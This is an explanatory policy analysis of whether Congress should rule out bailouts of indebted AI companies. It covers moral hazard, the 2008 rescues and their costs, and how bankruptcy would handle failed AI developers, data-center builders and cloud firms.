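One of the earliest and most optimistic assessments is *Financing the AI boom*, in which Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) judged in January that the risks to financial stability "appear moderate". They made this conditional on AI companies meeting high earnings expectations, and companies have since borrowed hundreds of billions of dollars. By October, their BIS colleague Eren (2026) had pointed in *Building AI on credit* to the rising share of AI spending that companies finance with long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet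 arrangements.

The debt is long-term, which is one of the better reasons to doubt a repeat of 2008. Investment banks such as Lehman Brothers borrowed much of their money overnight, so they could collapse within days of losing their lenders' confidence. A company that has borrowed for 15 years does not have to repay early because its lenders are nervous. It fails when it cannot make the scheduled payments, which may take years, so courts and regulators have time to prepare. The weak points are where investors or lenders can withdraw quickly, such as bond funds, bank credit lines and loans that builders must replace when construction ends.

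The evidence suggests that a slow, costly bust is more likely than a sudden collapse of the banking system. Insurers and private credit funds are the biggest uncertainty because outsiders know least about what they hold.

### Is any AI company too big to fail?

No AI company is officially labeled too big to fail. The Dodd-Frank Act lets regulators put a nonbank company under strict supervision if its distress could threaten the financial system, but the company must be mainly a financial business, which chipmakers and AI developers are not. In practice, whether a company is too big to fail depends on how much damage its failure would do and whether an ordinary bankruptcy could contain that damage.

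Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon come closest to being too big to fail in terms of size and connections. Banks, hospitals and government agencies run on their computers, and builders across the country have borrowed against these companies' promises to pay rent. If one of them stopped operating, the government would almost certainly step in. But they are among the companies least likely to fail, and a collapse in AI demand would probably cost them some years' profits and a lot of market value. Even in bankruptcy, a cloud business that customers need and pay for could keep running. Meta is similarly profitable, though far fewer essential services depend on it.

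Lenders to **Nvidia**'s customers depend on its guarantees, including a large one in Ohio. If Nvidia failed, AI companies would lose their main source of new chips, but the chips they already own would keep working. Another company could buy Nvidia's designs and orders and take on its staff through a court sale. Nvidia too would have to lose an enormous amount of business before it became unable to pay its debts.

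Oracle is a more realistic worry than the other hyperscalers, because it entered 2026 with much more debt relative to its profits. Many companies and public agencies keep their records in its databases, but the database business is old, profitable and easy to separate from its AI data centers. A reorganization could hurt Oracle's shareholders and bondholders badly without interrupting the databases.

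Unlike the hyperscalers, **OpenAI and Anthropic** could plausibly run short of money, but they have fewer direct lenders. Their failure would matter mainly because so many other companies depend on them as customers. If one of them stopped paying for computing, cloud companies would lose revenue, builders would lose tenants, and chipmakers would lose sales and the value of their stakes. Businesses that had built products on its models would have to switch to a competitor's, which may take weeks of work but is usually possible. On present evidence, either company's failure would severely shock the industry, but the financial system could probably absorb it.

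The smaller cloud companies and builders are the most likely to go bankrupt. They are also the easiest to let fail, because no single one is big enough for its failure to threaten the economy.

No single AI company therefore clearly meets the definition, which supports Schiff's claim in a narrow sense. But these companies depend on the same customers, and often on each other, so one failure makes the next more likely. Officials who would let one builder go bankrupt might act differently if ten builders, two cloud companies and a life insurer were in trouble in the same month. Many of the institutions that received help in 2008 were not especially large, but they were failing together. Lenders know this, and they may expect a rescue of the group even if they would not expect one for any of its members.

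## Whether a promise not to rescue changes behaviour

Schiff wants Congress to rule out a rescue before any crash. In the full text of his op-ed, *No AI company is too big to fail* (Schiff, 2026), he writes that investors "may be" counting on a bailout like the one in 2008. The case for speaking in advance rests on three premises:

1. Lenders who expect a rescue charge too little interest, so companies borrow too much.
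2. A statement by Congress makes lenders expect a rescue less.
3. Refusing a rescue does less harm than granting one.

The argument for ruling out a rescue fails in any of three cases. If lenders do not expect a rescue, Congress has no expectation to correct. If they expect one and do not believe Congress, a statement changes nothing. If refusing a rescue would do more harm than providing one, Congress would be wrong to keep its word, and lenders could foresee that Congress would break it.

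### How the hope of a rescue makes borrowing cheaper

*Moral hazard* means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. In a company with a lot of debt, it works mainly through the lenders, since a rescue usually protects them rather than the shareholders. A lender who expects to be repaid even if the company fails has less reason to study its accounts, demand collateral or turn down the loan. The company can then borrow at a low interest rate, and projects that would lose money at a rate reflecting their risk look profitable.

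The finance economists Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2019), presenting an early version of *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, used a simple approximation for the extra interest that a risky borrower pays each year:

extra interest ≈ chance of default × share lost × (1 − chance of rescue)

Suppose a company has a 5 percent chance of defaulting in a given year, and its lenders would lose 60 percent of their money if it did. Lenders who expect no rescue would need an extra 3 percentage points of interest to cover their expected losses. A 50 percent chance of a rescue that repays them in full would lower that to 1.5 points. If a resolution cuts the chance to 40 percent, they would need 1.8 points, which adds $300 million a year to the interest on $100 billion of debt.

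These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on how likely the company is to default:

| Invented borrower | Yearly chance of default | Extra interest if the chance of rescue is 50% | Extra interest if it is 40% | Added yearly cost on $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very safe | 0.1% | 0.03 points | 0.036 points | $6 million |
| Middling | 5% | 1.5 points | 1.8 points | $300 million |
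| Weak | 20% | 6 points | 7.2 points | $1.2 billion |

Even if lenders believed a statement ruling out bailouts, it would barely affect hyperscalers, whose debt is fairly safe with or without a rescue. It would matter most to small cloud companies and data-center builders. But lenders have little reason to expect the government to save any one of those companies, so the statement may do little to lower their expectations.

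A change of 0.3 points would also stop few projects, so Congress would have to greatly lower lenders' expectations of a rescue to affect what gets built. The hypothetical builder that borrowed $15 billion at 7 percent had about $350 million of rent left each year after its loan payments. At 7.3 percent it would have about $320 million left and would almost certainly still build. If lenders gave up all hope of a rescue and charged 8.5 percent, it would have about $190 million left, which might be too little to justify the risk.

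### What lenders expect for large banks

The best evidence that lenders count on rescues comes from the largest US banks, which long benefited from an implicit guarantee. A bank may pay a low interest rate because lenders expect a rescue or because the bank is safe. To distinguish between these explanations, Berndt and colleagues estimated how close each bank was to insolvency in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (2025), using its accounts and the prices of its shares, options and debt.

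In their model, a bank defaults when its assets fall to a certain level. The government may then put in enough money to restore the bonds to their full value, and take all the shares. Otherwise the bondholders lose money. If a bank's debt is cheap given how close the bank is to insolvency, its lenders must think a rescue likely.

The American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail?* (2025) applied the model to six banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup, from 2001 to 2023. Before the 2008 crisis, market prices implied about a 5 percent chance that the government would let such a bank's creditors take losses. That chance rose to about 10 percent after the crisis and eventually to as much as 20 percent. The banks' borrowing from large investors also became roughly 170 percent more expensive at a given risk of insolvency. The two results are consistent because the approximation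 makes extra interest proportional to the chance of no rescue, so a rise in that chance from 5 to 13.5 percent would increase the extra interest by 170 percent.

The direction of the change is more certain than the exact percentages. In 2019 the researchers could not estimate the chance of rescue both before and after the crisis, so they assumed one and estimated the other. Assuming 20 percent afterward gave 63 percent beforehand, far below the roughly 95 percent in the published study. Their presentation also cited a 2016 study by Acharya, Anginer and Warburton, which found that the Dodd-Frank Act had not significantly changed what investors expected.

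The premise that lenders price in rescues is well supported for banks, but the same study suggests that a statement would do little to change their expectations. Between the two periods, lenders saw Lehman Brothers fail, and Congress passed a law that created new ways to impose losses on a large bank's creditors. Lenders still thought a rescue about 87 percent likely on average. If those events reduced the expected chance of rescue by only 5 to 15 percentage points, the ten-point drop in the example above is probably too large for a resolution that changes no law.

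### Whether AI lenders expect one too

Nobody appears to have published comparable evidence for AI companies, and Schiff offers none in his op-ed. The bank study does not help, because Berndt and colleagues assumed in 2019 that companies other than large banks had no chance of a rescue.

Existing market prices show fear more clearly than confidence. A *credit default swap* works like insurance on a loan. The buyer pays a yearly fee, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. Reuters' *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles* (2026) reported record prices for insurance on US technology companies' debt in mid-October. The Chinese news site Guancha, relaying the Reuters figures, put five-year insurance on Oracle at 2.88 percent of the insured debt per year. For CoreWeave it was more than 10 percent. Prices for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia also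 set records but stayed much lower. *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* (DiMauro, 2026) described investors buying up this protection against Oracle and CoreWeave.

CoreWeave owes nearly $50 billion and spent about a quarter of its second-quarter revenue on interest. Its chief executive told staff that the market was misjudging the company and that its signed contracts could support its debt. His need to defend the debt suggests that lenders were not sure of a rescue.

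Still, the prices are consistent with some hope of a rescue. If lenders would lose 60 percent in a default without a rescue, Oracle's 2.88 percent fits either an almost 5 percent chance of default with no chance of rescue, or an almost 10 percent chance of default with a 50 percent chance of rescue. Telling these apart would require comparing AI companies with equally risky borrowers that nobody expects the government to save.

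The timing of price changes doesn't help much either. On November 25, two days after Semafor reported Schiff's plan, the price of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default rose by as much as 2.09 points to 15.34 percent a year, its largest increase on record, according to Li (李) of the Chinese news service Cailian Press. For a lower chance of rescue to explain the whole increase, that chance would have had to fall from, say, 50 percent to 42 percent in a day. It is much more likely that investors thought CoreWeave's risk of default had risen.

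Some of the money behind AI already has a formal guarantee at the state level. Dayen (2026) points out in *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble* that private equity firms with large AI holdings often own life insurers, and that state guaranty funds pay policyholders when such an insurer fails. The funds collect the money from surviving insurers, and many states let those insurers deduct the payments from their taxes. The guarantees have limits, but they give most policyholders little reason to ask what their insurer has bought. This creates moral hazard that a promise by Congress would not remove.

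### Why a sincere promise may not be believed

Lenders can have good reason to doubt a promise not to rescue, even when everyone involved is honest. Kydland and Prescott explained why in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government does not want people to build houses on a flood plain. If people knew that it would never build dams and levees there, they would stay away. But once the houses exist, protecting them is the best thing to do. People foresee this, so they build the houses, and the government builds the levees.

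Economists call this problem *time inconsistency*, meaning that the best plan today is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out. The builders on the flood plain only need to work out what the government will want to do later, even if they think it is sincere now.

The same reasoning applies to an AI crash. Suppose, for illustration, that refusing help would cost the economy $200 billion in lost output, while a rescue would cost $50 billion. Before the crash, Congress wants lenders to believe that no rescue will come. Afterward, refusing help cannot undo the bad loans, and a rescue looks $150 billion cheaper. Lenders can foresee this years in advance, so they have reason to doubt a promise not to rescue.

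A resolution affects Congress's decision only by making it embarrassing to back down. Suppose a bailout would cost $50 billion, and members of Congress dislike that embarrassment as much as spending another $20 billion. They will then keep their word if refusing a bailout would cost less than $70 billion, and break it if refusing would cost more. A resolution is therefore more believable when one company fails than when many fail together.

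Companies can respond to this by taking the same risks as everyone else. In *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (2012), Farhi and Tirole model banks that expect help only if many of them get into trouble at once. Some forms of help, such as an interest-rate cut, have much the same side effects however many banks they save, so officials avoid them until the trouble is widespread. Each bank does best by copying the others, because a bank that gambles alone can expect no help, while one that stays cautious earns less than its rivals and gains little from its caution.

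AI companies also depend on the same customers and chips, though for ordinary commercial reasons. The interest-rate cut matters more for Schiff's purpose because if the Fed lowered rates after an AI crash, every indebted AI company would benefit, and hardly anyone would call it a broken promise.

A government might still keep its word to protect its reputation. In *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency, and Optimal Regulation*, Chari and Kehoe (2013) find that a surprisingly large rescue leads people to expect future rescues, which can deter officials who care about later years. In their model, this only partly restrains officials, so they rescue some distressed companies and let others fail. Real officials may care less about the distant future than those in the model, since many will have left office before the next crisis.

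Lenders have ignored official denials of government backing before, and profited. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guarantee mortgages and sell bonds to investors. Federal law required their bonds to carry a statement that the United States did not guarantee them. Investors assumed the government would back the bonds anyway, and lent to the companies at rates close to the government's own. In September 2008 the government took control of both companies and protected the bondholders.

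### Four days in 2008

In September 2008, the House rejected a bailout during a financial panic, then approved one within the week. The Bush administration and the leaders of both parties supported a bill to let the Treasury spend up to $700 billion on the financial system's troubled assets. The House voted it down 228 to 205 on Monday, September 29. More than two-thirds of Republicans and 40 percent of Democrats voted against it, according to PBS NewsHour's *House Rejects $700 Billion Bailout; Stocks Plummet* (2008).

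The Los Angeles Times' *House rejects historic rescue as markets take a record dive* reported that members who voted no most often cited public opposition. They had more reason to stand firm than a resolution could give a senator now, since they would face voters in five weeks and had just voted against actual spending. But share prices were falling while they voted, and one Democratic leader walked around the chamber telling colleagues so. The S&P 500 lost 8.79 percent that day (ThinkAdvisor, *House Rejects Bailout Bill*, 2008), about twice its loss on November 5, 2026.

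The Senate passed an amended bill on Wednesday. On Friday, October 3, the House approved it 263 to 171, with 58 more votes in favor than on Monday, according to ABC30. The president signed it the same day.

Fear of a collapse was probably not the only reason for the reversal. CNNMoney's *Bailout becomes law* also credits heavy lobbying and several additions to the bill, including tax breaks and a rise in the limit on insured deposits from $100,000 to $250,000. Some members may have objected only to the terms of the first version. The second bill still drew three-quarters as many no votes as the first.

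For a lender, though, it is enough that a majority eventually approved the bailout. The episode suggests that legislators can sincerely oppose a bailout, vote against it on the record, and still fail to prevent it a few days later. After an AI crash, officials using emergency powers would not need legislators to approve a rescue.

### Laws that bind and limits on borrowing

A statute is harder to break than a resolution. Senators could simply ignore a resolution, but to get around a legal ban they would have to pass another law, which would take time and give opponents a chance to bargain. Even so, Block predicted in 2010, just after Congress had declared an end to bailouts, that a bad enough crisis would bring them back. She also expected indirect bailouts to continue even if Congress gave up the obvious ones.

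A law could forbid some kinds of help and allow others. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes a flat rule, such as no flood relief at all, from one that sets out in advance what the government will do in different situations. Congress could allow short-term loans to solvent companies against good collateral but forbid buying a failed company's bonds. Lenders would find this easier to believe than a total ban, because officials would have to refuse help only when refusing would do less damage.

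Rules on how a large bank should fail are open to the same doubt as promises not to rescue it. EDHEC's *Still Too Big to Fail?*, a note based on the bank study, said it was still unclear whether governments would have the resolve to impose losses on creditors. When Silicon Valley Bank later failed, officials let its bondholders lose money but protected its uninsured depositors.

Limits on borrowing work differently, by lowering the cost of refusing a rescue. In the example above, officials chose the $50 billion rescue because refusing would have cost $200 billion. If companies had borrowed less and refusing would have cost only $40 billion, officials would have preferred to refuse. Lenders could foresee that too, even without a promise from Congress.

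Chari and Kehoe favor limits on a company's debt relative to its value. When one company borrows more, it slightly increases the government's temptation to rescue all of them, and healthy companies then pay for the rescue through their taxes. No company counts that cost when it decides how much to borrow. In their model, debt limits remove the temptation, though the economy still does a little worse than it would under a government that could commit to no rescues. The published version, *Bailouts, time inconsistency, and optimal regulation* (2016), adds that powers to rewrite a failing company's contracts help but are not enough, and recommends taxing size as well. In Farhi and Tirole's model, by contrast, breaking large banks into small ones achieves nothing, because the small banks would still take the same risks together. They recommend limits on short-term debt, starting with the institutions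 that officials would be most tempted to save.

In the AI industry, those institutions are mostly the lenders. US regulators have no general power to cap what a data-center company borrows, but they can make banks hold more capital against AI loans, and state regulators can do the same for insurers. A limit on short-term debt would affect builders' construction loans and bank credit lines far more than 15-year bonds.

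Such rules would stop some projects that would have been profitable, and lenders might move the loans where regulators can't see them. Farhi and Tirole note that before 2008, banks got around capital rules by promising support to separate investment vehicles that had almost no capital of their own.

In his op-ed, Schiff urges regulators to take similar precautions before a crisis, and he mentions regional banks and pension funds as well as the largest institutions. *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Sherer's report for the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly campaign group, likewise urges policymakers to prepare now to resist demands for a rescue. On the economists' reasoning, such precautions would do more than a resolution to make a refusal believable. The reported sentence of Schiff's resolution does not mention them.

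### What Lehman's failure and the 2008 rescues cost

The premise that a refusal does less harm than a rescue is the hardest to test, because nobody can observe both outcomes of the same crisis. However, 2008 included both a refusal and a rescue.

Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008, with more than $600 billion of debts. The Fed had helped rescue a smaller investment bank, Bear Stearns, in March, so many lenders had expected help for Lehman too. The next day, a large money market fund that held Lehman's debt announced that it could no longer pay investors back in full. Investors began to pull their money out of similar funds, and banks became reluctant to lend to each other. The Fed opened its $85 billion credit line for AIG on September 16, ending the government's refusal to rescue large financial companies after about 24 hours.

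Nobody knows how much of the recession to blame on Lehman's collapse. Unemployment rose from about 6 percent in September 2008 to 10 percent a year later, but the recession had begun in December 2007, and other large institutions were failing at the same time as Lehman. Some of the damage probably came from surprise. Lenders might have lent Lehman less if they had known for years that it would get no help, which is a reason to rule out rescues early. An unreliable promise not to rescue is worse than a firm one, because lenders take risks while hoping for a rescue and panic when none comes.

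The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2024) put the final cost of the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) at $31 billion, while Lucas puts the cost of the crisis bailouts at $498 billion. Both figures can be right because they measure different things.

| | CBO | Lucas |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | TARP only | TARP, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, federal mortgage insurance, the Fed, the FDIC and a small-business lending fund |
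| When it measures the cost | After the last repayment | Around the time of each rescue |
| Cost of TARP | $31 billion | $90 billion |
| Total | $31 billion | $498 billion |

Most of the gap arises because the two figures cover different programs. Lucas counts $408 billion for programs outside TARP, including $311 billion for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The remaining $59 billion of the gap comes from measuring TARP differently.

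To see why the timing matters, suppose the government puts $100 into a failing bank, with a 70 percent chance of getting back $110 and a 30 percent chance of getting back only $30. On average it can expect $86, so the rescue costs at least $14 on the day it happens. The full cost is higher because private investors would want to be paid for taking the risk. If the government gets back $110, it later reports a $10 profit, even though it made a bad bargain. Lucas measures the cost on the day of the rescue, while the CBO's final report adds up the actual gains and losses.

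The CBO's estimates of TARP's cost fell as the economy recovered. In early 2010, it expected the program to cost $109 billion (*The Troubled Asset Relief Program*, 2010). Its *Report on the Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2018) attributes the low final cost partly to help from the Fed and other federal programs, which had also kept the recipients afloat. TARP therefore looks cheap partly because other public programs carried some of the risk.

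Congress also helped homeowners and the car industry through TARP. In the final accounts, programs to help homeowners avoid foreclosure had the largest net cost, $31 billion, and help for the car industry cost another $12 billion. Support for financial institutions ended with a net gain of $9 billion, despite a $15 billion loss on AIG. But by Lucas's measure, the banks still received a large subsidy when they needed it, whatever they repaid later.

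Lucas's total was about 3.4 percent of what the US economy produced in 2008. If the rescues prevented a further loss of output of that size, they were worth their direct cost. *The financial crisis bailouts* (Lucas, 2019) reports that most academic economists seem to think rescuing the critical institutions prevented something worse. Some argue that the government should also have saved Lehman, while others would have let more institutions fail so that their creditors bore more of the loss. None of the cost estimates includes the extra risks that lenders later took because they had seen the rescues, which is the cost that worries Schiff most.

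Lehman is also a poor guide to the failure of a single AI company, because Lehman relied on overnight loans and traded with financial firms all over the world. Refusing to rescue one AI developer or data-center builder would probably do less harm than rescuing it. That is much less certain for a group of banks or life insurers that had lent to many of these companies.

### The case for keeping rescue powers

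The best reason to keep emergency lending is that it can stop a panic. A sound company can fail if all its lenders refuse to renew their loans in the same week, and each may refuse only because it expects the others to. A public lender can prevent this at little cost, sometimes just by announcing that it is ready to lend. If Congress convincingly ruled out such loans in order to prevent reckless lending, lenders would have even more reason to pull out at the first bad news, which could make a run more likely.

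The usual reply comes from the nineteenth-century British journalist Walter Bagehot, who wanted central banks to lend freely in a panic, but only to sound borrowers, against good collateral and at a high interest rate. Under that rule, Congress could keep emergency loans and still refuse to cover losses. But officials must judge which borrowers are sound while prices are collapsing, and they will be tempted to give a large borrower the benefit of the doubt.

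Defenders of rescue powers also point to companies that did nothing reckless. A supermarket chain that cannot renew its loans after an AI crash did not gamble on AI, and letting it fail would not deter others from doing so. Opponents can accept this and still oppose helping AI companies, since the Fed can support lending to businesses in general. But a program broad enough to reach every sound company would also reach some AI companies and their lenders. The program could exclude them by name, but that could also shut out a healthy chipmaker and deepen the panic.

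Lucas argues more generally against trying to abolish bailouts, because strict rules impose costs every year, while the expected cost of a possible rescue is small in normal times, when a crisis is unlikely in any one year. A 2006 estimate put the value of the implicit guarantee for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac at only about $8 billion over ten years. Their rescue two years later cost $311 billion. Lucas treats this as an unusually bad outcome, but it also suggests that people tend to underestimate the cost of a guarantee until they have to pay for it.

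The argument from national security is newer and harder to dismiss. If the armed forces or intelligence agencies came to depend on one developer's models and that developer suddenly closed, they could lose a tool they could not quickly replace. A foreign buyer might also acquire the developer's technology or hire its researchers. No member of Congress could responsibly promise to accept these risks, whatever a resolution says, and a developer that understood this might seek government contracts partly for protection.

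Even then, the government would need the models, the staff and the computers, but it would have no security reason to repay the company's old lenders. It could pay the market price for the service while a court looked for a new owner, and it could use existing law to block a sale to a hostile buyer. Congress could promise to preserve an essential service if necessary but leave shareholders and lenders with their losses, and it would be more likely to keep that narrower promise.

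## Bankruptcy and household aid as the alternative to rescue

If the government let AI companies fail, courts could deal with most of them under existing law, often without models going offline or data centers standing empty. But much of what the House sponsors promise to workers, states and pension holders would need new legislation.

### How a bankruptcy works

Under Chapter 7 of the Bankruptcy Code, a trustee normally closes the business, sells its assets and divides the money among the creditors, who may recover very little. Full Circle Fiber, a Florida builder of telecom infrastructure, had less than $10 million in assets and at least $100 million in debts, according to Law360's *Fla. Fiber Infrastructure Co. Files Ch. 7 With Over $100M Debt*, so its creditors could expect less than 10 cents on the dollar.

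In Chapter 11, the company keeps operating while it reorganizes or looks for a buyer. U.S. Courts' *Chapter 11*, the court system's own guide, explains that the managers usually stay in charge, though a judge can replace them with a trustee for fraud, incompetence or gross mismanagement. A large case goes roughly like this:

1. The filing halts lawsuits, debt collection and repossessions. Chambers' *Insolvency 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, calls this a "breathing spell" that prevents a run on the company's assets.
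2. The company asks to pay its staff. It generally may not pay debts from before the filing, so even last week's wages need the judge's permission, as a guide from ABI, the American Bankruptcy Institute, explains.
3. It finds cash. Lenders often have a claim on the cash it already holds, and DailyDAC, a site for bankruptcy practitioners, notes that the company can spend that money only if the lender agrees or the court finds the lender adequately protected. Many companies also need a new loan, which usually ranks ahead of older unsecured debts.
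4. It decides which leases and contracts to keep, transfer to a buyer or break. Anyone whose contract it breaks can claim damages, but usually as an unsecured creditor.
5. It agrees with its creditors on a plan to cut its debts, or it sells the business to a buyer who takes it free of the old debts. A legal outline from ACC, an association of corporate lawyers, says companies often use Chapter 11 for such a sale.

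The law also sets the order of payment. Money from pledged property goes to the lender it was pledged to. The remaining money first covers the costs of the bankruptcy case, including repayment of the new loan, and then certain protected debts, such as taxes and up to $17,150 of recent wages per employee. Ordinary unsecured creditors share what is left in proportion to their claims. Shareholders come last and usually get nothing.

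### Who would get what from a failed AI developer

A hypothetical AI developer owes $12 billion on chips now worth $7 billion. It rents data centers for $2 billion a year, with 11 years left on the leases. Its model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), software and customer contracts would fetch $11 billion from a buyer who kept the business running. The developer borrows $2 billion to operate during its bankruptcy case and runs up $1 billion in fees, taxes and wages. The buyer has its own data centers and doesn't want the leases.

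| Creditor | Claim | Payment | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| New bankruptcy lender | $2 billion | $2 billion | 100% |
| Lawyers, tax offices, staff wages | $1 billion | $1 billion | 100% |
| Chip lender | $12 billion | $8 billion | 67% |
| Bondholders | $20 billion | $4 billion | 20% |
| Landlord | $3.3 billion | $0.66 billion | 20% |
| Suppliers and others | $11.7 billion | $2.34 billion | 20% |
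| Shareholders, including staff with shares | None | Nothing | None |

The chip lender gets $7 billion from the chips and 20 percent of the $5 billion still owed. The landlord expected $22 billion in future rent, but for a lease this long, bankruptcy law caps its claim at the rent for 15 percent of the remaining term. The landlord also gets the buildings back and can look for another tenant. If a chipmaker had guaranteed the rent, the cap would generally not protect the chipmaker unless it also went bankrupt.

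If the developer had closed on the first day, its weights and software might have sold for only $4 billion. After $1 billion of costs, the unsecured creditors would have received 7 to 8 cents on the dollar instead of 20. Creditors often accept a new loan that ranks ahead of their claims because they may recover less if the company closes immediately.

Customers might hardly notice a quick sale, because the buyer can copy the model's weights to its own computers. Those who had paid a year in advance could lose their money if the buyer did not take over their contracts. A customer with a license to run the weights on its own machines could usually keep using them, but one that reached the model over the internet could not force anyone to keep it running.

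The staff are harder to transfer. No court can make researchers stay, and their shares in the old company are worthless. If they leave, rivals will soon have better models and the weights will lose value.

McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, describes a $5 billion loan to the AI developer xAI that lets its lenders take over a cluster of 200,000 chips near Memphis and rent it out until they are repaid. But about 9 percent of such chips fail each year, so the lenders would also need staff who could keep the cluster working. Feeley (2026), in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, expects most of the recoverable value to lie in sites with a power connection, since the rental price of one popular chip fell about 57 percent between late 2023 and October 2025.

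Lenders can reduce this risk by tying a loan to a contract with a strong customer. CoreWeave was seeking $4.3 billion against its contract with Meta, according to *CoreWeave Reportedly Markets $4.3B GPU Loan Tied to Meta Contract* (Voltgrid News, 2026). If CoreWeave failed, its lenders would have a strong reason to keep the chips running, because Meta's payments would repay them. An expert quoted in *What happens if your neocloud fails?* (Kulp, 2026) likewise expects a failed cloud company's assets to be sold at a new price rather than disappear.

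The most likely buyers are the companies that already dominate the industry, an outcome the House sponsors want to avoid. A large rival may outbid a newcomer because it gains from removing a competitor. If the rival offered $11 billion and the newcomer $10 billion, choosing the newcomer would cost the unsecured creditors $1 billion, or 2.5 cents on the dollar. Antitrust agencies can still challenge the sale, but they have less time than usual, and the rival can argue that the developer would otherwise close. Congress could tell judges to give competition more weight, though creditors would bear the cost.

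### Character.AI's bankruptcy

No hyperscaler, leading AI developer or large data-center builder appears to have gone bankrupt in 2025 or 2026. The best recent test is a much smaller company, Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI and filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), relaying figures from 404 Media, reports that the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff in the first eight months of the year. By August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

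Character.ai stayed online and subscriptions continued, but the company warned in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would wind down the platform if it found no suitable buyer. The buyer, a newly formed company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, raised its opening bid of $10 million to more than $32 million for the brand, apps, models and other assets. Disney bid $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive license to some of the technology, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Together the bids come to about 5 percent of the company's $1 billion valuation in 2023.

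Character.AI's platform did not go to a technology giant, which is mildly encouraging for the House sponsors. But the company had less to sell than a leading developer would, because it had stopped developing its own base models and was adapting models that anyone can download.

In Character.ai's bankruptcy, the user data was more contentious than the models. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general objected to the transfer of chat histories and wanted the buyer to keep the original privacy commitments. The company says accounts of users under 18 will not transfer. A judge was due to consider both sales on December 7 and 8.

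Builder.ai, a London company that sold AI-assisted app development, fared worse in 2025. A lender seized $37 million from its accounts, leaving it unable to operate, and its American business filed for Chapter 7 the following month. In the United States, an earlier Chapter 11 filing might have stopped such a seizure. Data centers can also stay in use after their owner goes bankrupt. Core Scientific, a bitcoin-mining company, went through Chapter 11 between December 2022 and January 2024 and then rented much of its capacity to CoreWeave.

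### Orderly liquidation is for financial companies

The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act created a separate process, *orderly liquidation*, for financial companies whose failure could endanger the financial system. For most of them, the boards of the Fed and the FDIC must each recommend it by a two-thirds vote before the Treasury secretary can start it. If the company objects, a federal court reviews the decision, but the process goes ahead if the court does not rule within 24 hours.

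The FDIC then takes over the company and normally has three to five years to wind it down. It can use Treasury money but must recover any shortfall from large financial companies, as the Congressional Research Service's *Orderly Liquidation Authority* (2017) explains. In 2018 the Congressional Research Service noted that officials had never used the process. The FDIC handled Silicon Valley Bank's failure in 2023 under its older powers over banks.

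A company counts as financial only if at least 85 percent of its revenue comes from financial activities. An AI developer that earned $20 billion from its models and $1 billion in interest would be at about 5 percent. A chipmaker or an ordinary cloud company would not qualify either. Orderly liquidation could apply if a large investment firm failed because of its AI loans, while state regulators would handle a failed life insurer.

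### WorldCom and Global Crossing

The telecom bust after 2000 is the most encouraging precedent for letting AI companies fail, because two large companies went bankrupt without their networks shutting down. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide fiber-optic network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with $12.4 billion in debts. WorldCom, a phone and internet company with about 20 million customers, followed in July with roughly $41 billion in debts and a large accounting fraud.

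WorldCom left bankruptcy in April 2004 under the name MCI, with about $6 billion in debt. Most of its bondholders received around 36 cents on the dollar, and its old shares became worthless. Banks rather than the government financed its bankruptcy. Singapore Technologies Telemedia bought 61.5 percent of Global Crossing, which had also gone bankrupt, for $250 million. A Hong Kong company had planned to join the purchase but withdrew during a US national-security review. The government might block foreign buyers of an AI developer, which would leave more of the bidding to large American rivals.

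Bankruptcy preserved the networks, but the companies did not stay independent. Verizon bought MCI in 2006 for about $8.5 billion, and Level 3, another network operator, bought Global Crossing in 2011. While WorldCom was in bankruptcy, rivals complained that it would emerge with an unfair advantage because they still had to pay their debts. A cautious AI developer could make the same complaint about a reckless competitor that had shed its debts in bankruptcy.

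Fiber can carry traffic for decades, and engineers can increase its capacity by changing the equipment at each end. AI chips lose most of their value within years. The precedent therefore applies better to data-center buildings and power connections than to chips.

### General Motors and Chrysler

In 2009 the US government financed the bankruptcies of Chrysler and General Motors (GM), at a time when few private lenders could have done so. Chrysler filed on April 30 and GM on June 1. The Treasury lent GM $30.1 billion to operate in bankruptcy, on top of earlier loans. Within about six weeks of filing, each company sold its viable business to a new company that did not take on most of the old debts.

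The Treasury received 60.8 percent of the new GM. A health-care trust for retired union members got 17.5 percent, the Canadian and Ontario governments 11.7 percent, and the old company's creditors 10 percent. GM's old shareholders got nothing. The Treasury recovered about $39 billion of the $49.5 billion it had put in.

At Chrysler, secured lenders with $6.9 billion in claims received $2 billion, or 29 cents on the dollar. The union's retiree health trust, an unsecured creditor, got a majority of the new company's shares and a $4.6 billion note. Three Indiana funds, including pension funds for teachers and state police, were among the secured lenders and went to court to stop the sale, arguing that it put the retirees ahead of them. The government replied that the new company was giving the trust those benefits because it needed the union's workers. The Supreme Court let the sale go ahead.

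H.Res. 1642 could not have forbidden these loans, but clause 1(B) would have put the House on record against them, because they kept insolvent companies operating. The sponsors may not want that result, since the House text includes a promise to protect workers, and GM's workers would probably have done worse in a liquidation. The resolution could make an exception for public loans made in bankruptcy, provided that they are repaid first and that old shareholders and lenders get nothing from them. Even such a loan would be at least partly a bailout if no private lender would match its terms and it spared suppliers or retirees their losses.

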